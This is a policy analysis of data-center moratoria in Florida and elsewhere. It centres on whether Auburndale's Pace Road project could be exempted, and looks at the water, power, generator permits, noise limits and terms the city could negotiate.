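In June, Herman (2026) reported in *DeSoto County fast-tracked data center project, now commissioners may hit pause* that DeSoto County leaders saw a possible economic lifeline in a massive data center proposed for the site of a decommissioned power plant. They had sped up reviews and interpreted county rules in ways that helped the project advance, though its environmental effects remained largely unknown. The county later approved a moratorium that spared the project's rezoning applications, Suncoast Searchlight reported.

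The law alone cannot explain the difference between these counties, because both could have refused the rezoning. DeSoto's attorney advised excluding pending applications, and caution may have been part of the reason. But DeSoto had also been speeding up a project and had an obvious interest in not stopping it. This is the best evidence in the group that a government may exempt a project as a policy choice, even when the owner's legal position is weak.

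Officials in DeSoto are on record promoting the project there, but no similar record has come to light in Auburndale, so the DeSoto case doesn't show that Auburndale's staff had the same motive. Staff emails with the developer from before the November plans arrived would be the best place to look for such a record.

### Legal caution and a withdrawn moratorium

Indiantown's council gave up a pause, at least temporarily, because it was worried about lawsuits. The 4–1 vote, which Garcia reported in September, kept the village's existing rules in place while it sought another legal opinion. That avoids a lawsuit over the moratorium but gives developers time to file applications, and each complete application makes it harder to apply a later pause to that developer. Palm Beach County's commissioners instead announced a hold first, and lawyers spent the next 11 weeks on the ordinance.

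Anyone with a plausible claim can sue over a moratorium, however it is worded, so a more realistic aim is an ordinance that a city can probably defend successfully at a cost it can afford. By that standard, Indiantown's delay makes sense if the draft had a particular defect that lawyers could fix. If the council is waiting for certainty, developers may file applications for everything they want to build before it acts.

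Commissioners in Hill County, Texas, adopted a moratorium and then rescinded it after a lawsuit, Belefanti reported on June 4, 2026, in *Hillsboro County Commissioners rescind moratorium after lawsuit filed*. The basis for the suit is unclear, but a landowner could have argued that the county had no authority to pause development. Texas counties have only the powers that the state constitution and statutes give them, and most have no general zoning power.

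If that was the reason, the case has little bearing on Auburndale. Florida's constitution gives cities broad powers of their own, and state statutes require them to adopt land development regulations. Even Texas treats cities differently from counties. A Texas statute lets cities adopt moratoria under strict conditions. In many cases it limits a pause on commercial property to an initial 90 days, which is probably why Fort Worth chose that length.

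Hill County's withdrawal shows that a lawsuit can end a moratorium before a judge rules on it. A small government may decide that defending its moratorium is not worth the legal fees, even if its position is sound, and Auburndale's officials could decide the same.

### Approvals that came before the opposition

Fort Meade has no moratorium, so its project needed no exemption. The developer, Stonebridge, already had its zoning change and tax break when the protests began, and the city later backed the project despite the delays of spring 2026. FOX 13 reported that Stonebridge promises 450 jobs and tax revenue, and that the project still needed more approvals. State officials were relieved about that. It is unclear how many of those approvals the project has since obtained.

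A pause in Fort Meade now would face much the same problem as one in Auburndale, since the city has already given the developer, Stonebridge, its zoning. The main difference is that Stonebridge itself requested the zoning for a data center, so it could argue more convincingly than the Pace Road owner that it had relied on the city's decision.

An older example comes from Fairfax County, Virginia, which has many more data centers. In September 2024 its Board of Supervisors adopted stricter permanent rules, including larger setbacks from homes, but allowed certain site plans already under review to continue under the old ones. The best-known of these projects was Plaza 500, a data center planned beside the Bren Pointe townhouses near Alexandria. Neighbors had campaigned for the stricter rules but then learned that they would not apply to Plaza 500. The building's present status is unclear.

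Virginia's vested rights statute lists the government acts an owner can rely on, such as approval of a site plan, but filing a plan is not on the list. Fairfax therefore seems to have given some owners more protection than the statute required. Governments often choose to do this when they change zoning, partly because changing the rules halfway through a review seems unfair, and partly because it removes the opponents most likely to sue.

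### Where Auburndale fits

No moratorium in this group has clearly ended the project that prompted it. The only outright rejection was in Palm Beach County, in an ordinary zoning vote on an application that the moratorium there did not cover.

The most important difference between projects that escaped a moratorium and those that did not seems to be whether they still needed a vote by elected officials. Project Tango gives the best comparison, because the same owner made two requests for the same land. Elected commissioners refused the request that needed their approval, and staff granted the other. But the requests differed in size, and the decisions came 12 weeks apart, with a legal threat in between. Two other projects do not fit the pattern. DeSoto's escaped the pause although it still needed a rezoning, while North Port's applicant filed a site plan on land with suitable zoning and may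 still have to wait 18 months for a final answer. Ten places are too few to show what causes a project to escape, especially since most acted within the same few months and their lawyers were reading one another's ordinances.

The Pace Road project resembles those that went ahead in most respects. The city has zoned the land, two buildings are standing, and the owner filed its plans before news of the moratorium. The project's weak point is the wording of its zoning. Palm Beach County's 2016 approval included a data center, while the uses in Auburndale's 2023 minutes include only "information sciences".

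Palm Beach, DeSoto and Fairfax counties all protected applications already filed. Auburndale's staff reportedly based the city's exemption on what the zoning allows instead, which is unusual. A rule based on complete applications would be easier to defend to residents, because anyone could check when an application was filed.

Auburndale could also let the exempt project's application move forward while keeping some control over the result. Palm Beach County reserved the power to attach conditions, and North Port withheld final approval. Both approaches carry more legal risk than a simple exemption.

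## What an exempt data center must still obtain

If Auburndale exempted the Pace Road project, the owner would still need several permits, as well as connections to the city's water system and the power grid. The exemption would only let city staff keep reviewing the plans under the current rules. State agencies and the electric company make many of the remaining decisions, and a city moratorium does not bind them.

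| Approval | Who decides | Main standard | Likely effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site plan changes | City staff, or the commission for a large change | The plan approved with the 2023 zoning, and the city code | A redesign, unless the equipment fits nowhere else |
| Building permits | City building and fire officials | Florida's building and fire codes | Corrected drawings |
| Water and sewer service | City utility | Available capacity | A smaller or drier design, or no project |
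| Consumptive use permit | Southwest Florida Water Management District | Need, harm to other users and the public interest | A different water source or cooling method |
| Electricity | Tampa Electric, under state regulation | A duty to serve on approved terms | Delay, higher cost or a smaller load |
| Generator air permit | Florida Department of Environmental Protection | Emission limits | Fewer or cleaner engines, or fewer hours |
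| Noise | City code enforcement | The limits in the city code | Fines and repairs after opening |

### Plans and building permits

Building officials check the construction drawings, and fire officials review features such as battery rooms and fuel storage. Turning storage space into computer halls may count as a change of occupancy, which can trigger stricter requirements for exits and sprinklers. The city must issue the permit if the drawings meet these technical standards. State law also lets an owner hire a private firm for plan review and inspections, so a shortage of city staff need not delay the work for long.

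The city has a little more room for judgment on site plans, especially if the owner has to add a generator yard. But under section 166.033 of the Florida Statutes, a city that refuses a site plan must cite its legal authority for doing so. It also cannot withhold approval just because a state agency has not yet issued a permit. It can only require the owner to obtain the state permits before starting work.

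Thorough staff comments may still discourage a developer, as they perhaps did with Project Swan in Lakeland.

### The project's water estimate

The project's own estimate of 4,665 gallons of water a day is about what 16 homes use, at 300 gallons each. Despite the objections at the November workshop, nobody seems to have published a different estimate. Commander's article does not describe the cooling method or specify whether the estimate covers the first phase of 350 megawatts or the full 700.

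Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. At full load, the first phase would produce 8.4 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day, so removing all of it by evaporation would take roughly 3.4 million gallons. The project's estimated 4,665 gallons would remove about 0.14 percent of that heat. The estimate can be right only if the center gets rid of almost all its heat without evaporating water, for example with air-cooled chillers. Developers do build data centers that way, but dry cooling generally needs more electricity in hot weather, and its many fans make noise.

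The number may be based on the size of the workforce rather than on a cooling design. It equals exactly 15 gallons for each of 311 workers, and Florida's septic tank rules assume 15 gallons per shift for an office worker. That could be a coincidence, but the city should ask for the calculation.

The state questioned a similar estimate in Fort Meade. The developer, Stonebridge, first discussed 140,000 gallons of water a day and later said 50,000, which would supply bathrooms and break rooms but not cooling, according to WUSF's *Fort Meade is one step closer to building Florida's first hysperscale AI* (2026). FloridaCommerce (2026), the state's economic development department, wrote to the city that the figure "appears woefully underestimated" for a data center of 4.4 million square feet.

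Fort Meade's estimate is about 11 gallons a day per 1,000 square feet. The Pace Road estimate is about 10, if the warehouses there are the 462,840 square feet that the city approved as Buildings 1 and 2. Judged by floor area alone, the state's doubts about Fort Meade's estimate apply equally to Auburndale's. But floor area is a poor guide to water use, which depends mostly on the cooling method, and the department called its review preliminary.

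### Who controls the water

Auburndale's own utility would supply the data center's water. Before a Florida city approves a building permit for new development, state planning law requires it to check with the water supplier that there will be enough water by the time the building opens. Auburndale would therefore be checking with its own utility. The city cannot refuse service because a customer is unpopular, but it can if it lacks capacity. Sewer service also depends on capacity, though a dry-cooled center would produce little wastewater.

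The city's own consumptive use permit limits how much water it can withdraw. The Southwest Florida Water Management District, a state agency, issues these permits in Auburndale's part of Polk County. An applicant must show that the use is reasonable and beneficial, will not interfere with existing legal users, and is consistent with the public interest. The public interest requirement gives the district more discretion than a building official has.

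If the data center bought all its water from the city, the city's permit would normally cover it. Under the district's ordinary thresholds, the owner would need its own permit if it drilled a large well or withdrew at least 100,000 gallons a day. The project's estimated water use is less than a twentieth of that amount. But the 2026 state data center law adds separate water permit rules for large centers, so the project may need its own permit even if it stays below the ordinary thresholds.

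Even a modest demand for water can be a problem, as it was in Fort Meade. The city commission had already unanimously approved a data center there when the water district sent the city a letter in April 2026. *Fort Meade AI data center project hits roadblock over new water rules* (Cuomo, 2026) reported that rules approved the previous December barred the city from using its existing water infrastructure to supply the center. The amount at issue was up to 50,000 gallons a day.

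Auburndale is in the same district, so its staff should find out which rule the letter applied. If the rule restricts data centers as a type of customer, it could affect Pace Road no matter how little water the project uses. If it concerns how much of a city's permitted supply is left, the effect on Pace Road depends on how much Auburndale has left.

### The shortage in Haines City

Haines City, east of Auburndale, is the clearest local example of a data center delayed by a lack of water. Cielo Digital Infrastructure wanted to build a 300-megawatt campus there on 74 acres along Marion Road and State Road 544. It asked the city about utility service for 150,000 gallons a day, but the project stalled in June 2026 because the city did not have enough water for it (Bayron, 2026, *Haines City data center project stalled by water capacity shortage*).

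The city had been asking the water management district for a larger allocation since 2022. It wants permission to withdraw 16.42 million gallons a day, according to Baxtel's *Cielo Digital*, more than twice what it now uses. The water shortage stopped the project before Cielo submitted a formal development application, and before zoning or a moratorium became an issue.

The published figures do not fully explain the shortage. Oladimeji (2026) reported in *Florida Data Center Project Delayed by Lack of Available Water Supply* that the city could produce 10 million gallons a day and was using slightly more than seven million. That seems to leave almost three million, about 20 times what Cielo wanted. The city has probably promised much of the difference to homes and businesses that are approved but not yet built. Its permit may also limit pumping to less than the city's capacity.

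Haines City could recover if the district grants the larger allocation, and Cielo could return with a design that uses less water. The shortage has delayed the campus but may not have ended it. Still, the request has been open since 2022, so a developer could wait a long time.

### Whether water could stop Pace Road

The Pace Road project would use 4,665 gallons of water a day, about 3 percent of what Cielo requested. That amount would matter only in a severe shortage. If each of the 15,600 Auburndale residents counted in the census uses 100 gallons a day, the data center would add 0.3 percent to their combined use of about 1.56 million gallons. Its share of the utility's total supply would be even smaller, since the utility also serves businesses.

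News reports on the dispute do not give Auburndale's permitted water withdrawal, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose a city may withdraw 6 million gallons a day, uses 5.2 million, and has promised 700,000 to approved projects. It has 100,000 gallons a day left, which would easily cover the Pace Road estimate but not Cielo's request.

A small change in the cooling design could use up that margin. If the first phase removed only 3 percent of its heat by evaporation at full load, it would need about 100,000 gallons of water a day. Some dry systems spray water on their coils during hot afternoons, when household and lawn water use is also highest. The city should therefore ask for the project's highest daily demand as well as its average.

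Auburndale has reason to be careful about water because the wider region's supply is limited. Fort Meade draws from the Upper Floridan Aquifer, which provides drinking water to about 11 million people, and water planners have long warned that population growth is outpacing what the aquifer can provide, WUSF reported. Polk County is also within the Central Florida Water Initiative area, where additional withdrawals may face restrictions, according to Tampa Bay 28. Based on the published estimate, a water shortage probably would not stop the Pace Road project, though it could stop a version that relied heavily on evaporation.

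### How much electricity 350 megawatts is

Megawatts measure how fast a building draws electricity. Multiplying its full rated load by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the most energy it could use in that time. Data centers run day and night but seldom at full load, so the table also shows the result at 80 percent of it. The assumed electricity use of a Florida home is 13 megawatt-hours a year.

| Load | Average use | Megawatt-hours a year | Equivalent Florida homes |
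|---|---|---|---|
| 350 MW, first phase | 80% | 2,452,800 | About 189,000 |
| 350 MW, first phase | 100% | 3,066,000 | About 236,000 |
| 700 MW, full build | 80% | 4,905,600 | About 377,000 |
| 700 MW, full build | 100% | 6,132,000 | About 472,000 |

The first phase would use well over half as much electricity as all of Polk County's roughly 300,000 households, and the full project would use more. Commander relayed the two load figures from Tampa Bay 28's reporting. Residents objected to the electricity demand, but there is no report that they disputed the figures.

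### Who would supply the power

The utility is very likely Tampa Electric, which Baxtel lists as the supplier for a planned 76-acre data center in Auburndale, probably the same site. Tampa Electric's peak demand is somewhat more than 4,000 megawatts, so the first phase could add about 8 percent. The utility's 2025 ten-year plan forecasts the phosphate industry's demand separately, and a data center this large would also warrant its own forecast.

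Florida law requires the electric utility to provide reasonably sufficient service to anyone who applies, on terms that the Public Service Commission approves. The utility therefore has little freedom to refuse a customer permanently, but it does not have to connect 350 megawatts immediately. Its engineers must first study whether the existing lines and power plants can handle the load, and the utility may need a new substation or transmission line.

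An old CommercialCafe listing for a Pace Road campus suggests that getting full power could take time. Only 50 of the 350 megawatts listed were available in 2025. If the campus was the Hillwood site, that was a seventh of the first phase's power. The owner could open part of the center while waiting for the rest of the power.

Tampa Electric told Tampa Bay 28 that it would evaluate new data center customers carefully to protect existing customers and grid reliability. State rules already let a utility charge a customer for the cost of new lines that the customer's expected payments would not cover. Under the 2026 data center law, the Pace Road project should have to pay the full cost of its service. No news report describes a contract between the owner and Tampa Electric, or states how much capacity the owner has reserved or what it would owe if it used less.

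At Fort Meade, the state complained that there was no clear plan for supplying the power or deciding who would pay, according to Tampa Bay 28. Auburndale's commissioners could raise the same concerns about Pace Road, but they could not set electricity rates or order Tampa Electric to refuse service to the project.

In a June campaign ad, Byron Donalds promised a plan to protect ratepayers from data center costs, Commander reported. As governor, he will have some influence, because Florida's governor appoints the members of the Public Service Commission and the water district's board and chooses the head of the environmental department. Those officials must still apply the standards in state law. An applicant can challenge the refusal of a water or air permit before an administrative law judge, and residents can challenge an approval if it would substantially affect them.

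### Backup generators

Commander's article does not give the number of generators planned for Pace Road. The California Energy Commission's *Walsh Data Center* describes an 80-megawatt center with 33 diesel generators. At the same ratio, a 350-megawatt center would have about 144, and a 700-megawatt center about 289. These estimates are only illustrative, because a different operator might choose larger engines or leave some of its computing without backup.

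The Florida Department of Environmental Protection would decide whether the engines met air pollution rules. Small sets of emergency generators can be exempt from permits if they burn little fuel, but a set this large almost certainly could not be. The department must issue a permit if the applicant gives reasonable assurance that it will meet the emission limits. If the application were weak, the department could ask for cleaner engines or a cap on fuel, which would change the project without stopping it.

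Federal rules generally allow an emergency engine up to 100 hours of testing and maintenance a year and do not limit its hours during a power failure. Testing each of the 144 engines for even one hour a month would produce 144 engine-hours of noise and exhaust monthly. The owner could run many engines together on one loud day or spread the tests over many quieter days. Air permits mainly cover pollution, so it would be useful for the city to negotiate the test schedule.

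### Noise after the center opens

Cooling fans run all the time, unlike generators, which run only occasionally. Doubling the number of identical fans adds about 3 decibels. The noise study for Project Tango counted five chillers instead of about 180 cooling modules. If the machines were equally loud and equally far away, the real level would be about 16 decibels higher than the study's estimate, which most people would hear as roughly three times as loud.

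The exemption would not cancel any noise limits already in Auburndale's code, so the city could still enforce them. It would usually do so after the center opened, when moving the equipment is expensive. Florida law normally caps a small city's fine at $250 a day for a first violation and $500 a day for a repeat. A center that paid $500 every day would owe $182,500 a year, less than 0.3 percent of the annual tax revenue promised from the project. The city could also ask a court for an injunction, and neighbors could sue for nuisance. These remedies are stronger than fines, but they are slow and depend on good measurements. The city should measure the sound at nearby homes now, before anyone installs the fans.

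### What the city could negotiate

In response to local opposition, Hillwood's Polish business agreed to build its data center in the Michałowice commune farther from homes, according to DCD's *Real estate developer Hillwood Polska changes data center design in Poland*. The company cannot move the Auburndale warehouses, but it could put the generators and chillers on the side away from homes.

Auburndale could also ask for a closed cooling loop, but a daily limit on water use would protect the city better. A closed loop recirculates the same water past the servers, yet it can pass its heat to cooling towers outside that evaporate a great deal of water. Fort Meade's 20-year agreement with Stonebridge sets a daily limit of 50,000 gallons of city water, the Miami Herald reported.

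Auburndale could borrow wording for other terms from Fort Worth's proposed rules, which cover cooling design, grid costs, setbacks, and noise. Chernicoff (2026), in *Fort Worth's Data Center Test*, argues that these rules could make a project's fit with its neighbors measurable. Auburndale's contract could address the same subjects and include a nighttime sound limit at the property line, fixed hours for generator tests, and independent measurements after each phase opens. It should also state what happens if the owner exceeds a limit, such as having to switch off equipment until it is fixed.

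The city could also ask the owner to pay for a larger water main or extra fire equipment, but only if the payment relates to the project's effects and is roughly proportional to them. The US Supreme Court applied this limit in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), after a Florida water district refused a permit to a landowner who had declined to pay for work on other land. A Florida statute lets owners sue for damages over demands that break this rule. Auburndale could probably charge for the share of a pipe that the data center needs, but not for a new library.

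Use by right weakens the city's bargaining position because the owner can refuse every extra term and still insist on its permits. If the project needed a rezoning, the commission could vote no, so the developer would have a strong reason to offer better terms before the vote. On Pace Road, the city has already granted the permission that the owner would have made the most concessions to get. If the city threatened to delay a complete building permit application, it would invite a lawsuit that it would probably lose.

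The owner still has reasons to bargain. It may need a vote to add outdoor equipment to the site plan, and it would probably want clearer zoning before expanding beyond the first two buildings. Its lenders would also prefer a project that neighbors are not challenging in court. Auburndale could offer a development agreement that protects the center from later rules in return for firm limits on water and noise. Those limits would help residents more if they covered the expansion to 700 megawatts.

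Some Lakeland officials see advantages in converting warehouses to data centers. Commissioner Stephanie Madden argued that smaller data centers might be appropriate in existing warehouses if they brought fewer truck trips than another distribution center, according to LkldNow's *Lakeland approves one year moratorium on data centers*. Her argument applies less to Pace Road, where a data center would not be small and the zoning already bars distribution as the main use of the first two buildings. But something will occupy those buildings, and a quiet data center with a strict water limit could be easier to live beside than a busy factory. To get that kind of data center, Auburndale would have to secure limits on noise and water before the owner has its permits and orders the cooling equipment.
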